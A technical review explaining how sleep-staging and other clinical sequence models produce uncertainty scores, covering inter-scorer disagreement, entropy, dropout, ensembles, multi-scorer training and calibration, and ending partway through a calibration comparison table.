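# Uncertainty scores from sleep-staging and other clinical sequence models, and whether they help clinicians decide when to intervene

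## What clinical sequence models do, and why experts disagree about the right label

Clinical sequence models label long medical recordings piece by piece. Some assign a sleep stage to every half-minute of an overnight recording. Others find abnormal rhythms in a day of heartbeats, or update a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) every hour. Most recent models are deep neural networks, which learn the task from recordings that people have already labelled. The models make mistakes, but a clinician who has to check every label gains little from using them. Researchers therefore give each prediction an uncertainty score, which is meant to be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. The clinician can then check only the doubtful pieces.

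That plan requires agreement on what counts as an error, but in sleep medicine, trained people often label the same 30 seconds of signal differently.

### How a night becomes a hypnogram

Polysomnography (PSG) is an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing and heart activity. A sleep technologist gives each 30-second piece, or epoch, one of five labels under American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) rules. The 30-second length is a convention rather than a physiological requirement. *AnySleep* (Grieger, Raskob and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the days when people scored sleep on paper strips.

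*Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies* (Van der Plas, Verbraecken and colleagues, 2021) describes what the technologist looks for in each stage. Wake has fast brain waves (alpha, at 8–13 cycles a second, and beta above that), high muscle tone and eye blinks. N1, the lightest sleep, has slow eye movements. N2 has sleep spindles (short bursts at 11–16 cycles a second) and K-complexes (large single waves). N3, deep sleep, is scored when slow waves fill at least a fifth of the epoch. REM sleep has rapid eye movements and low muscle tone.

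The resulting sequence of stages is the hypnogram. In the recordings behind *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment*, a night averaged 960 epochs, of which 48% were N2 and only 7% were N1. Clinicians use the hypnogram to measure total sleep time, how long the patient took to fall asleep, and how long they lay awake afterwards. It also affects other measures, such as the apnoea–hypopnoea index, which doctors use to grade sleep apnoea. The index is the number of times per hour of sleep that breathing stops or becomes shallow, and the hours of sleep come from the hypnogram.

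Help with sleep staging can save something like half an hour a night at most, because staging is only part of manual scoring. *SleepTransformer* (Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) cites the usual figure of two hours a night as a reason to automate staging, but that figure includes other scoring tasks. *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* timed twelve scorers, who needed a median of 33 minutes for the stages alone and 135 minutes when they also marked leg movements, breathing events and arousals (brief disturbances of sleep). *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023) measured about 71 minutes for a whole record at a Singapore hospital. Technologists in *World of ScoreCraft* took about two seconds per staging decision, or 32 minutes for 960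 decisions, which is consistent with the 33-minute median.

### From signal to five probabilities

SleepTransformer, the model that Phan and colleagues built, is a fair specimen of how a sequence model works. It reads a single brain-wave channel.

1. The software turns each epoch into a small picture of which frequencies were present when: 29 time steps by 128 frequency bands.
2. A first network compresses that picture into one list of numbers, a summary of the epoch taken by itself.
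3. A second network takes the summaries of a run of neighbouring epochs, typically 20 to 30 of them (10 to 15 minutes of sleep), and revises each summary in the light of the others. Learned weights set how much each neighbour counts.
4. A last layer converts each revised summary into five probabilities that add up to one, for Wake, N1, N2, N3 and REM.

A sequence model labels a whole run of epochs in one pass. Human scorers also use context, because under the AASM rules the stage of some epochs depends on the epoch before. Van der Plas and colleagues used a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), which let them measure how much each input contributed to the model's labels. Information from the previous epochs accounted for 45.6% of the total contribution, and information from the following epochs for 35.6%.

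If a model assigns an epoch probabilities of 0.02 for Wake, 0.41 for N1, 0.52 for N2, 0.01 for N3 and 0.04 for REM, the hypnogram shows N2, just as it would if N2 had received 0.99. An uncertainty score distinguishes these two cases. One common score is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

During training, the developer adjusts the network to put more probability on the stage the human scorer chose. Usually one person scores each recording, and each label assigns all the probability to a single stage, so the labels don't record when another scorer would have chosen a different stage, such as N1.

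### How often trained scorers agree

Raw percentages flatter scorers, because some agreement happens by luck. Take two people who sort 100 epochs into sleep and wake. Each marks 80 as sleep and 20 as wake, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Two people handing out labels blindly in the same proportions would already agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance the scorers covered:

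κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 80% agreement. Zero is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement is lower with five stages. The two sets of experts that Choo and colleagues compared agreed on 78.3% of epochs with a κ of 0.70, which implies chance agreement of about 27%. By convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Fleiss' kappa, a closely related measure for more than two scorers, is interpreted the same way.

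Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring*, pooled 11 studies and found an overall κ of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.81), but only 0.24 for stage N1. The overall figure is higher than the figure for any single stage. *Polysomnography in Transition*, a review that covers the meta-analysis, explains that the overall figure came from seven studies and the stage figures from four.

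In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten experienced scorers from seven sleep centres each scored the same 50 nights, using the same software and the same edition of the rules. Overall κ was 0.71. All ten agreed on 48% of epochs, but on only 4.3% of those that the majority scored as N1.

Much better agreement is possible. Choi, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, report a κ of 0.93 for three scorers and 30 patients from one hospital. Each scorer had at least ten years' experience, and the three trained together on the manual beforehand to align their criteria. (One of the paper's four authors works for a company, HoneyNaps USA.) The result shows how closely a small group can agree on how to apply the rules, but gives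 little idea of how well scorers at another hospital would agree with them.

| κ between human scorers | Lee and colleagues, 11 studies | Nikkonen and colleagues, 10 scorers | Choo and colleagues, 2 sets of experts | Choi and colleagues, 3 scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Wake | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
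| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| REM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Scorers often disagree about N1, partly because it is a short, transitional stage, so a large share of its 30-second epochs contain a change of stage. An epoch that starts as one stage and ends as another has no clearly correct label. Nikkonen and colleagues found that agreement dropped at stage changes throughout the night and recovered during long stretches of one stage. N1 also lacks a dependable marker. Scorers recognise the onset of sleep largely by the fading of the alpha rhythm, but roughly one person in ten shows no alpha rhythm on closing their eyes.

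Transitions explain only part of the disagreement. In the same data, confusion between N1 and N2 rose with the number of changes between those two stages, but the link was weak for Wake and N1 and for N2 and N3. Scorers' individual habits account for some of the rest. One scorer found 3,023 minutes of N1 in the 50 nights and another found 987. For N3, some scorers may measure every slow wave against the rule while others judge the overall appearance of the epoch. Pairs of scorers from the same centre had κ values of 0.78 to 0.85, and the lowest value for any pair was 0.58.

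Nikkonen and colleagues suggest that much of this disagreement may matter little for sleep apnoea, since its measures mostly depend on total sleep time and the split between REM and other sleep. Confusing N2 with N3 affects neither, but scorers also disagree about total sleep time. In their data, the scorer who found the most sleep and the scorer who found the least differed by about 37 minutes a night. With identical breathing events, that gap changes the apnoea–hypopnoea index by about 9%.

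### Two reasons for a model to be unsure

The reference label is therefore an unreliable standard for grading a model. Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized Scorer Modeling* that a model that reproduced its reference hypnogram perfectly might only be reproducing one scorer's opinion. In the two public datasets they used, five scorers labelled every night, and all five agreed on 57% to 59% of epochs. In *SLEEPYLAND*, Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025) tested a combination of several networks on the same recordings, none of which had been used to train the networks. The combination matched the panel's consensus better than the best individual scorer did, with 85.2% against 80.8% in healthy people and 80.2% against 75.9% in people with sleep apnoea, on an accuracy measure that counts the five stages equally. When a model this accurate disagrees with a single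 technologist's label, the technologist may well hold the minority view.

A model's uncertainty can therefore have two sources. Data uncertainty (also called aleatoric) comes from an ambiguous or noisy recording, such as an epoch that is half N1 and half N2, and more training data would not remove it. Model uncertainty (epistemic) comes from what the model has not learned, for example when a patient's illness or medication was absent from the training recordings. More training data could reduce it.

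Van der Plas and colleagues offer a rough way to see both at once. They had 50 nights that four to seven experts from one hospital had each scored, and they asked of every epoch whether the experts had settled on one stage and whether their model had. "Settled" meant that no other stage was more than a third as likely as the leading one. The shares of all epochs were:

| | Model settles on one stage | Model splits between two |
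|---|---|---|
| Experts settle on one stage | 63.3% | 19.1% |
| Experts split between two | 4.7% | 7.8% |

In the remaining 5% or so, either the model or the experts spread over more than two stages. The 7.8% looks like data uncertainty, since both the experts and the model found the signal ambiguous. The 19.1% looks more like model uncertainty, since the experts could read epochs that the model could not. If so, most of this model's uncertainty was reducible. However, the split depends on an arbitrary cut-off and a few experts, and one changed label can move an epoch from one category to the other. The proportions also come from a 2021 random forest and may not hold for a current deep network. In the 4.7%, the model was sure but the experts were divided, so a score that depends on the model's own uncertainty will not flag those epochs.

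With a deep network, the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to separate. In REM sleep behaviour disorder, the muscles stay active during REM sleep and people act out their dreams. *Hypnogram and Hypnodensity Analysis of REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder* reports that staging models spread their probabilities more widely over these patients' REM sleep than over that of people with sleep apnoea. The disorder itself may blur the stages, or the models may handle it badly; the study could not establish which. Human scorers struggle with such patients too. For *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, a second person rescored 31 nights, 21 of them chosen because the model and the original scorer had disagreed badly. Agreement between the two people (κ = 0.54) was slightly lower than agreement between the model and the original scorer (κ = 0.59).

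The distinction matters when experts review doubtful epochs. An expert can correct the model if it is uncertain because its training data included no similar patients, but if the signal is ambiguous, the expert only adds one more opinion, and another expert might have given a different one. Many flagged epochs will be ambiguous. Dei Rossi and colleagues used the uncertainty of their combined networks to predict where the five human scorers would disagree. Given one disputed and one undisputed epoch, the prediction ranked the disputed one higher about 83% of the time.

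### Other recordings, and what a score is for

The same questions arise for other signals. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and models label its beats or rhythms. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records brain waves. Every PSG includes an EEG, but hospitals also record EEGs alone, sometimes for days, and models search them for seizures and related patterns. Intensive-care units collect heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and other data over time, which a model can use to estimate risk every hour. The label for these models usually concerns what is happening inside the patient, or what will happen next, so a panel of experts cannot determine it from the trace alone.

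Whatever the signal, a hospital can use an uncertainty score in three ways. The simplest is to show it and let the clinician decide what to do. Van der Plas and colleagues would display both candidate stages with their likelihoods wherever their model is split between two. The software can also flag cases beyond a set threshold for review, as Phan and colleagues propose when they suggest deferring low-confidence epochs to an expert. Or the software can withhold its answer on those cases. This removes one opening for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but it creates more work.

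*An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight* (Holm, Jouan and colleagues, 2024) describes software that withholds a score from any epoch it classifies as a "gray area". This leaves a gap in the hypnogram, which flags the epoch for a technologist to score. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.73 on a technologist's advice because the original setting left too many gaps.

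## How an uncertainty score is computed

A sleep-staging network outputs five probabilities for every epoch, and the uncertainty scores that take the least computation are calculated from these with simple arithmetic. Other methods run the network many times, train a second network to predict the first one's mistakes, or train the network on labels from several scorers instead of one.

### Scores from one set of probabilities

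The last layer of a staging network first produces a raw score z for each stage, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p(stage) = exp(z for that stage) / (sum of exp(z) over all five stages)

The simplest uncertainty score uses only the highest of these probabilities. If N2 has the highest probability, at 0.52, the model's confidence is 0.52. N2 has a 48% chance of being wrong, provided the probabilities are accurate.

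Entropy uses all five probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the stages, and a stage with zero probability adds nothing. The unit is the bit. A tie between two stages has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. Five equal probabilities give the maximum, log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Phan and colleagues divide the entropy by this maximum, so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and subtract the result from 1:

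confidence = 1 − H / log₂ C

Here C is the number of stages. Entropy can distinguish an epoch with two candidate stages from one with five, even when their highest probabilities are equal. For example, an epoch with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and one with (0.5, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125) both have a highest probability of 0.5. The first has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, and the second has 0.5 × 1 + 4 × 0.125 × 3 = 2 bits. The maximum entropy for five stages is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so their confidences are 1 − 1/2.32 = 0.57 and 1 − 2/2.32 = 0.14.

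| Probabilities | Highest probability | Entropy (bits) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.5, then 0.125 four times | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0.75, then 0.0625 four times | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.44 |
| 0.52, 0.41, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.40 |

This extra information can make the score a worse guide to whether a label is wrong. Suppose the software flags every epoch with a confidence below 0.5, a threshold that Phan and colleagues use in their examples. It flags the fourth epoch in the table, whose label has a 25% chance of being wrong, but passes the third, whose label has a 30% chance, and the first, which is an exact tie. Doubt between only two stages can't exceed 1 bit, so the confidence can't fall below 0.57. In practice the other stages usually get a little probability, and about 2% is enough to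 bring a tie below the threshold. Still, much of the doubt in sleep staging is between two neighbouring stages, and the entropy-based score gives those epochs relatively high confidence. The highest probability is a better guide to how likely a label is to be wrong, and Phan and colleagues mention it as an alternative that may be more precise.

Neither score depends on which stages are in doubt. A tie between N2 and N3 gets the same score as a tie between N2 and Wake, although only the N2–Wake tie affects total sleep time.

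### Which kind of uncertainty entropy measures

Phan and colleagues write that their entropy deals only with "knowledge uncertainty", their term for model uncertainty, and that they leave data uncertainty to future work. This is hard to reconcile with the framework for human scorers and automated models that van Gorp, Huijben and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Certainty about uncertainty in sleep staging*. The framework distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty by whether more training data would reduce them. Data uncertainty is inherent in a particular measurement set-up, as de Chazal, Mazzotti and Cistulli (2022) explain in their editorial on the framework, *Automated sleep staging algorithms*.

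During training, each epoch of a recording adds a penalty of −log₂ p, the cross-entropy loss, where p is the probability that the network gave to the scorer's label. If the network cannot tell 100 epochs apart, it has to give all of them the same probabilities, even if scorers labelled 60 as Wake, 20 as N1 and 20 as N2. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an average penalty of 1.82 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.37 bits, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the probabilities towards the proportion of epochs that scorers gave each label. Another thousand recordings of the same kind would not change the 60:20:20 split, so by the framework's test the remaining entropy is data uncertainty.

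In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of 53 papers on brain, heart and muscle signals, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reach the same conclusion about neural networks in general. They report that the probabilities from a single network capture data uncertainty but not model uncertainty, which makes the network overconfident on cases unlike its training data. Phan and colleagues' results fit this conclusion better than their statement does. Their low-confidence epochs were mostly N1 and often lay at a change of stage, where human scorers disagree.

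The opposite of the statement is closer to the truth, but it is also too simple. The argument about 100 identical epochs assumes that the network has learned the shares correctly, and a network with little training data may not have. When Phan and colleagues trained a network on data from 78 people alone, its accuracy was 81.4%. Accuracy rose to 84.9% when they started from a network already trained on a database of several thousand people. Some of the first network's errors were therefore reducible, but a single set of probabilities doesn't show which ones.

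An expert's review can also resolve data uncertainty when the expert has signals that the model lacks. SleepTransformer uses one brain-wave channel, while a technologist also has eye movements and muscle tone. *DeepSleepNet-Lite* (Fiorillo, Favaro and Faraci, 2021) describes another one-channel model, which labelled 19% of N1 epochs as REM. More one-channel recordings might never settle such epochs, but a technologist can often settle them by looking at the eye channels.

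### Several predictions for the same epoch

Many different networks can fit the same training recordings about equally well. Their outputs should be similar for familiar kinds of epoch but may differ for unfamiliar ones. The amount by which they differ is therefore a sign of model uncertainty, and measuring it requires more than one network.

Monte Carlo dropout obtains the different answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one connection. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Fiorillo and colleagues, the first to use the method for sleep staging, left it on:

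1. They fed the network 90 seconds of signal: the epoch to label and one neighbour on each side.
2. They switched off connections at random, each with a probability of 50%, and recorded the five probabilities.
3. They repeated this 30 times with a new random selection each time. Further repeats barely improved the labels.
4. For each stage, they computed the mean and the variance of its 30 probabilities. The stage with the highest mean became the label.

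They then tried two ways of choosing 5% of epochs, or about 54 per recording, for a physician to review. One selected the epochs with the lowest mean probability for the chosen stage, and the other selected those with the highest variance across the 30 runs. Selecting by mean found more errors. One likely reason is that selecting by variance misses an epoch when all 30 runs give the chosen stage a probability of 50%.

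A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design. The developer trains each on the same recordings from a different random starting point, then averages their probabilities. Five to ten networks are usually enough. De Jong and colleagues rate ensembles as the best available method for estimating model uncertainty, partly because they performed better than dropout in a comparison on altered medical signals.

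With either method, entropy can be split into two parts. If T predictions p₁ to p_T have the average p̄, then:

H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_T) + disagreement

The left side is the total entropy, the first term on the right is how unsure the individual predictions are, and the disagreement is whatever remains. (Its technical name is mutual information.) Two pairs of networks, choosing between two stages, show the difference:

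| | Networks give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Both networks give (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Disagreement | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

The averages are identical, so a clinician who saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart. In the left-hand column, each network assigns a fairly high probability to a different stage, which suggests model uncertainty. In the right-hand column, both networks split the probability between stages, which suggests that the epoch itself is ambiguous (data uncertainty).

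If a hospital could reliably separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty, it could reserve expert review for the epochs where review helps. De Jong and colleagues explain that for the other epochs, the 2022 framework would call for another recording or a different test. They conclude that current methods cannot support this, because the two estimates rise and fall together and high data uncertainty hides model uncertainty.

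Because disagreement is total entropy minus average entropy, it must be small when average entropy is near its maximum. With two stages, total entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, so if the average is 0.9 bits, disagreement cannot exceed 0.1 bits, however little the networks have learned about this sort of patient. Softmax also shrinks disagreement when the networks are confident. If the gap between the raw scores for N2 and N3 is +1 in one network and −1 in another, their probabilities of N2 are 0.73 and 0.27, a difference of 0.46. If the gaps are 5 and 3, which also differ by 2, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, a difference of only 0.04. De Jong and colleagues suggest measuring the variance of the raw scores instead.

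Networks trained on the same recordings can share the same gap in what they learned and so agree on a wrong answer, whatever formula is used to compute the uncertainty score.

### A second network that predicts mistakes

Entropy and disagreement are indirect, since neither comes from training on actual mistakes. An auxiliary confidence network does. The developer runs the finished staging model on recordings that a person has scored, and gives each epoch a mark m: 1 if the model's label matches the scorer's, and 0 if it doesn't. A second network then learns to predict the mark. If its output is q, its penalty for each epoch is:

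−[m log q + (1 − m) log(1 − q)]

After training, q estimates the probability that the label is right, so the developer can use it directly as a confidence score. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice*, Bechny, Monachino and colleagues added such a network to U-Sleep, a staging model that several research groups have adapted. Fiorillo and colleagues mention an earlier staging system with a similar design, in which a small second network after the main one produced both the final stage and a confidence score.

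A second network can learn patterns that a fixed formula misses. For example, predictions with a highest probability of 0.8 might be correct 90% of the time in N2 but 60% of the time in N1. If the second network receives information about the signal, it could also learn that predictions with the same probability are less reliable in noisy recordings.

The method needs scored recordings that the staging model was not trained on, because a network makes unusually few errors on its own training data. A mark of 0 means only that the model's label did not match one scorer's, and that scorer may hold the minority view. Where scorers split 60:40, even the best possible label matches only 60% of the time, so the second network learns to output 0.6. That score helps find disputed epochs, but it does not separate the staging model's errors from the scorer's. The second network's confidence can also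 be as wrong as the staging model's for patients unlike those in its training data.

### Learning from several scorers

If a single network's probabilities mainly capture disagreement among scorers, a developer can try to make them match the distribution of labels that a panel of scorers would give. A hypnodensity graph shows the network's probabilities through the night as five coloured bands whose heights add up to one.

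Even without special training, a model's probabilities move towards the share of scorers who would choose each label, as the example of the 100 epochs showed. This happens even if only one person scored each recording. There is some evidence that the resulting probabilities resemble the label shares of a real panel. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* compares the label shares from 12 human scorers with the probabilities from an automatic system that uses heart and breathing signals instead of brain waves. The two graphs look alike, even for the night on which the scorers agreed least. This suggests that much of the ambiguity lies in the patient's sleep and not only in how people read brain waves, although a visual comparison of selected nights is weak evidence.

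Multi-scored recordings allow a more direct approach. The usual practice is to take a majority vote and train on the winner, which throws the disagreement away. Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases*, instead mixed the majority label with the shares of the votes, which they call the soft consensus:

target = (1 − α) × majority label + α × soft consensus

Suppose five scorers label an epoch Wake, Wake, Wake, N1 and N2. The majority label is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the soft consensus is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0). With α = 0.5, the network learns from the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0). This is a form of label smoothing, which also affects calibration.

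Fiorillo and colleagues trained two networks this way on three databases, with five or six scorers per night. Similarity to the panel's hypnodensity graph rose by up to 6.4%. They chose α by trying several values. Only α = 1 would fully reproduce the panel's disagreement, and the choice of α affects which epochs a clinician would get to check. The panel's actual split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an entropy-based confidence of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the softened target. With a threshold of 0.5, a network that learned the target perfectly would leave this epoch unflagged, although two of the five scorers disagreed with the majority label.

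Hoseini and colleagues use multiple labels differently. For each scorer, they trained a random forest to reproduce that person's labels and counted how often it confused one stage with another. From these counts they estimated the probability of each of the five stages given each label the scorer might assign. To label an epoch, they added each stage's probabilities across the five scorers' labels and chose the stage with the highest total. A scorer whose N3 labels are hard to reproduce but whose REM labels are easy therefore has less influence on N3 than on REM.

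The result is again a single label, so the disagreement is lost, although dividing the totals by five would give a set of probabilities for each epoch. The loss is greatest in N1, where all five scorers agreed on only 12% of epochs. The weights are also a problem because they measure how well a random forest can reproduce a scorer's labels, and the labels of a consistent but eccentric scorer are easy to reproduce. In healthy people, random forests reached 86.1% accuracy on the new labels, against 85.0% on the labels supplied with the dataset. Because random forests had helped to make the new labels, some improvement would be expected even if those labels were no closer to the truth.

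### What each method costs

| Method | Extra work before use | Extra work for each recording |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability or entropy | None | Almost none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already uses dropout | Typically 30 to 100 runs instead of one |
| Ensemble | Training and storing perhaps 5 to 10 networks | One run per network |
| Second network | Training one more network on separate scored recordings | One run of the second network |
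| Several scorers' labels | Having each training recording scored several times | None |

For sleep staging, the computing time hardly matters. Labelling 960 epochs 30 times each takes 28,800 runs. Fiorillo and colleagues put one run of their small network at a few milliseconds, so a night takes a minute or two. Repeated runs are a greater burden for a device that monitors a patient continuously, and de Jong and colleagues warn that a hundredfold increase in computation could rule out dropout for such devices. When a model is trained on several scorers' labels, the main burden is the scorers' time. At 33 minutes per scorer for the stages alone, five scorers need nearly three hours for one night.

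A plain network's probabilities require no extra computation and are often quite good, so de Jong and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a method that needs more first compare it with those probabilities. Few of the papers they reviewed made this comparison.

### What changes when epochs form a sequence

All these scores treat each epoch separately, but its neighbours affect both the label and the confidence. In recordings from 20 people, Fiorillo and colleagues counted how often each stage occurred between each pair of neighbouring stages. An epoch between two Wake epochs was itself Wake 99.1% of the time. A program given only the two neighbouring stages, and no signal from the epoch itself, could assign Wake a probability of 99.1%, which gives an entropy of less than 0.1 bits. This prediction would usually be right, but it would be wrong with the same high confidence on the rare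 occasions when the patient fell asleep for half a minute.

A sequence model combines this kind of information with the signal, and its probabilities do not show how much each contributed. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, the network labelled epochs near a change of stage largely by giving weight to epochs further from the change. This is often sensible, since human scorers use context too, but an epoch can receive a high confidence score even when its own signal is unclear.

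Scoring shorter pieces of a recording can help when the sleep stage changes within an epoch. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* notes that U-Sleep's confidence is available for pieces as short as three seconds. If an epoch is half N1 and half N2, U-Sleep might then assign high confidence to each half instead of low confidence to the whole epoch.

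Errors also come in runs. If a model mistakes the start of a deep-sleep period for N2, it will probably make the same mistake in the next two epochs. This can make a reviewer's work easier. Van der Plas and colleagues plan guidelines that would let an expert settle a long doubtful period by scoring only a few of its epochs. But runs of errors seriously complicate measures of the whole night.

Suppose a physician wants to know how much REM sleep a patient had, and how far that figure might be off. Adding up the REM probabilities of all the epochs gives a sensible best estimate. It does not give the margin of error. Take a stretch of 40 epochs, or 20 minutes, in which each epoch has a 50% probability of being REM. The best estimate for the stretch is 10 minutes. If the epochs were independent, like 40 coin tosses, the standard deviation would be √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.2 epochs, or 1.6 minutes,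 and the true figure would almost certainly lie between 5 and 15 minutes. But perhaps one scorer would call the whole stretch REM and another would call none of it REM. Then the answer is either 0 or 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The 40 epoch scores are the same in both cases. What differs is how the epochs vary together:

variance of the total = sum of the epochs' variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs

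Epoch scores contain nothing about the covariances, so no way of adding them up can recover the second term.

van Gorp, van Gilst and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Impact of Inter-Rater Disagreement on Sleep Statistics*, get around this by generating whole hypnograms. Their network, U-Flow, belongs to a class called normalizing flows, which learn to turn random numbers into realistic data. Given one PSG and a set of random numbers, it produces a complete hypnogram that a scorer might plausibly have drawn. With 1,024 sets of random numbers it produces 1,024 hypnograms. The software calculates REM time, or any other measure, separately for each, and the spread of the results is the uncertainty. Statisticians call this posterior sampling.

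The researchers trained U-Flow on 719 nights, 74% of which had only one scorer. They tested it on 70 nights with six scorers each and compared it with two ways of getting 1,024 hypnograms from an ordinary network. The first drew a stage for every epoch independently, according to its probabilities, and produced hypnograms that changed stage too often. The second used Monte Carlo dropout and produced too few changes of stage. In one typical recording, the six scorers' figures for time in N3 ranged from 0 to 50 minutes. The two alternatives gave values tightly clustered around 20 and 30 minutes, which would have made the figure look nearly certain. U-Flow came much closer to the scorers' spread.

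U-Flow's advantage was less uniform over the whole test. Van Gorp and colleagues compared the predicted spread with the panel's for 11 measures, including total sleep time and the time in each stage. U-Flow was significantly better than the next-best method for eight of them on a statistic that heavily penalises too narrow a spread, and for three on a statistic that gives the mismatch in the measure's own units, such as minutes. It was not significantly better on either statistic for the time taken to reach REM sleep, a measure where, according to van Gorp and colleagues, scorers' disagreement could affect a diagnosis of narcolepsy.

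The test nights all came from middle-aged women with suspected breathing disorders, and six scorers give only a rough idea of how much a larger group would disagree. U-Flow also models only the disagreement between scorers (data uncertainty). If a patient's sleep is unlike anything in the 719 training nights, all 1,024 hypnograms could match one another and still be wrong.

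## Calibration, prediction sets and the choice of a review threshold

A hospital that has an uncertainty score for every epoch still has to decide which epochs a technologist should check. To help with that decision, the scores should rank wrong labels as more uncertain than correct ones. They should also be calibrated, so that labels with a confidence of 80% are correct 80% of the time.

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence scores separating correct labels from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model labels 84% of epochs correctly and assigns every label a confidence of 84%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a technologist find the errors. Now suppose an equally accurate model assigns 99% to every correct label and 98% to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, since none of the labels at 98% are correct, but a technologist who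 checked the 16% of epochs with the lowest confidence would find every error.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The software sorts labels into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more labels:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b and n is the total. An example with 1,000 epochs and three bins:

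| Confidence | Epochs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.8 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. The formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction. This model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. These opposite gaps partly cancel in the overall averages, so the model's average confidence over all 1,000 epochs (82.5%) exceeds its accuracy (77%) by only 5.5 points. The ECE equals the overall difference only when all the gaps are in the same direction.

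Errors can also cancel inside a bin. The labels in the top bin could be correct 90% of the time overall, but 96% for N2 and only 50% for N1. So a low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence is right for each stage or each patient. In intensive care, calibration can also differ between medical conditions.

### Label smoothing and soft targets

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2020), in *TRIER*, described their work as the first to raise the issue of calibration in sleep staging. They were concerned with overconfidence, which arises because the penalty in ordinary training keeps falling as the probability given to the scorer's stage approaches 1. A network large enough to memorise its training epochs can therefore lower the penalty by making its probabilities more extreme, without becoming more accurate on new patients.

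Label smoothing changes the target so that extreme probabilities no longer earn the lowest penalty. With five stages:

target = (1 − α) × scorer's label + α × (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

Uniform label smoothing with α = 0.1 gives the scorer's stage a target of 0.92 and each of the other four stages 0.02. In 2021, Fiorillo and colleagues compared uniform smoothing with smoothing that depends on the neighbouring stages. In their recordings, an epoch between Wake and N1 was Wake 50.3% of the time and N1 49.5% of the time. If the scorer called such an epoch N1, the neighbour-based version with α = 0.2 gave targets of about 0.90 for N1 and 0.10 for Wake. A Wake epoch between two other Wake epochs kept a target of 0.998 for Wake, so this version puts most of the uncertainty at changes of stage.

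They tested both versions on 39 recordings from 20 people, with and without Monte Carlo dropout (repeated runs with random connections switched off):

| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Accuracy with dropout | Confidence with dropout | ECE with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 93.4% | 0.111 | 83.0% | 89.0% | 0.060 |
| Smoothed evenly | 82.8% | 80.5% | 0.023 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 0.055 |
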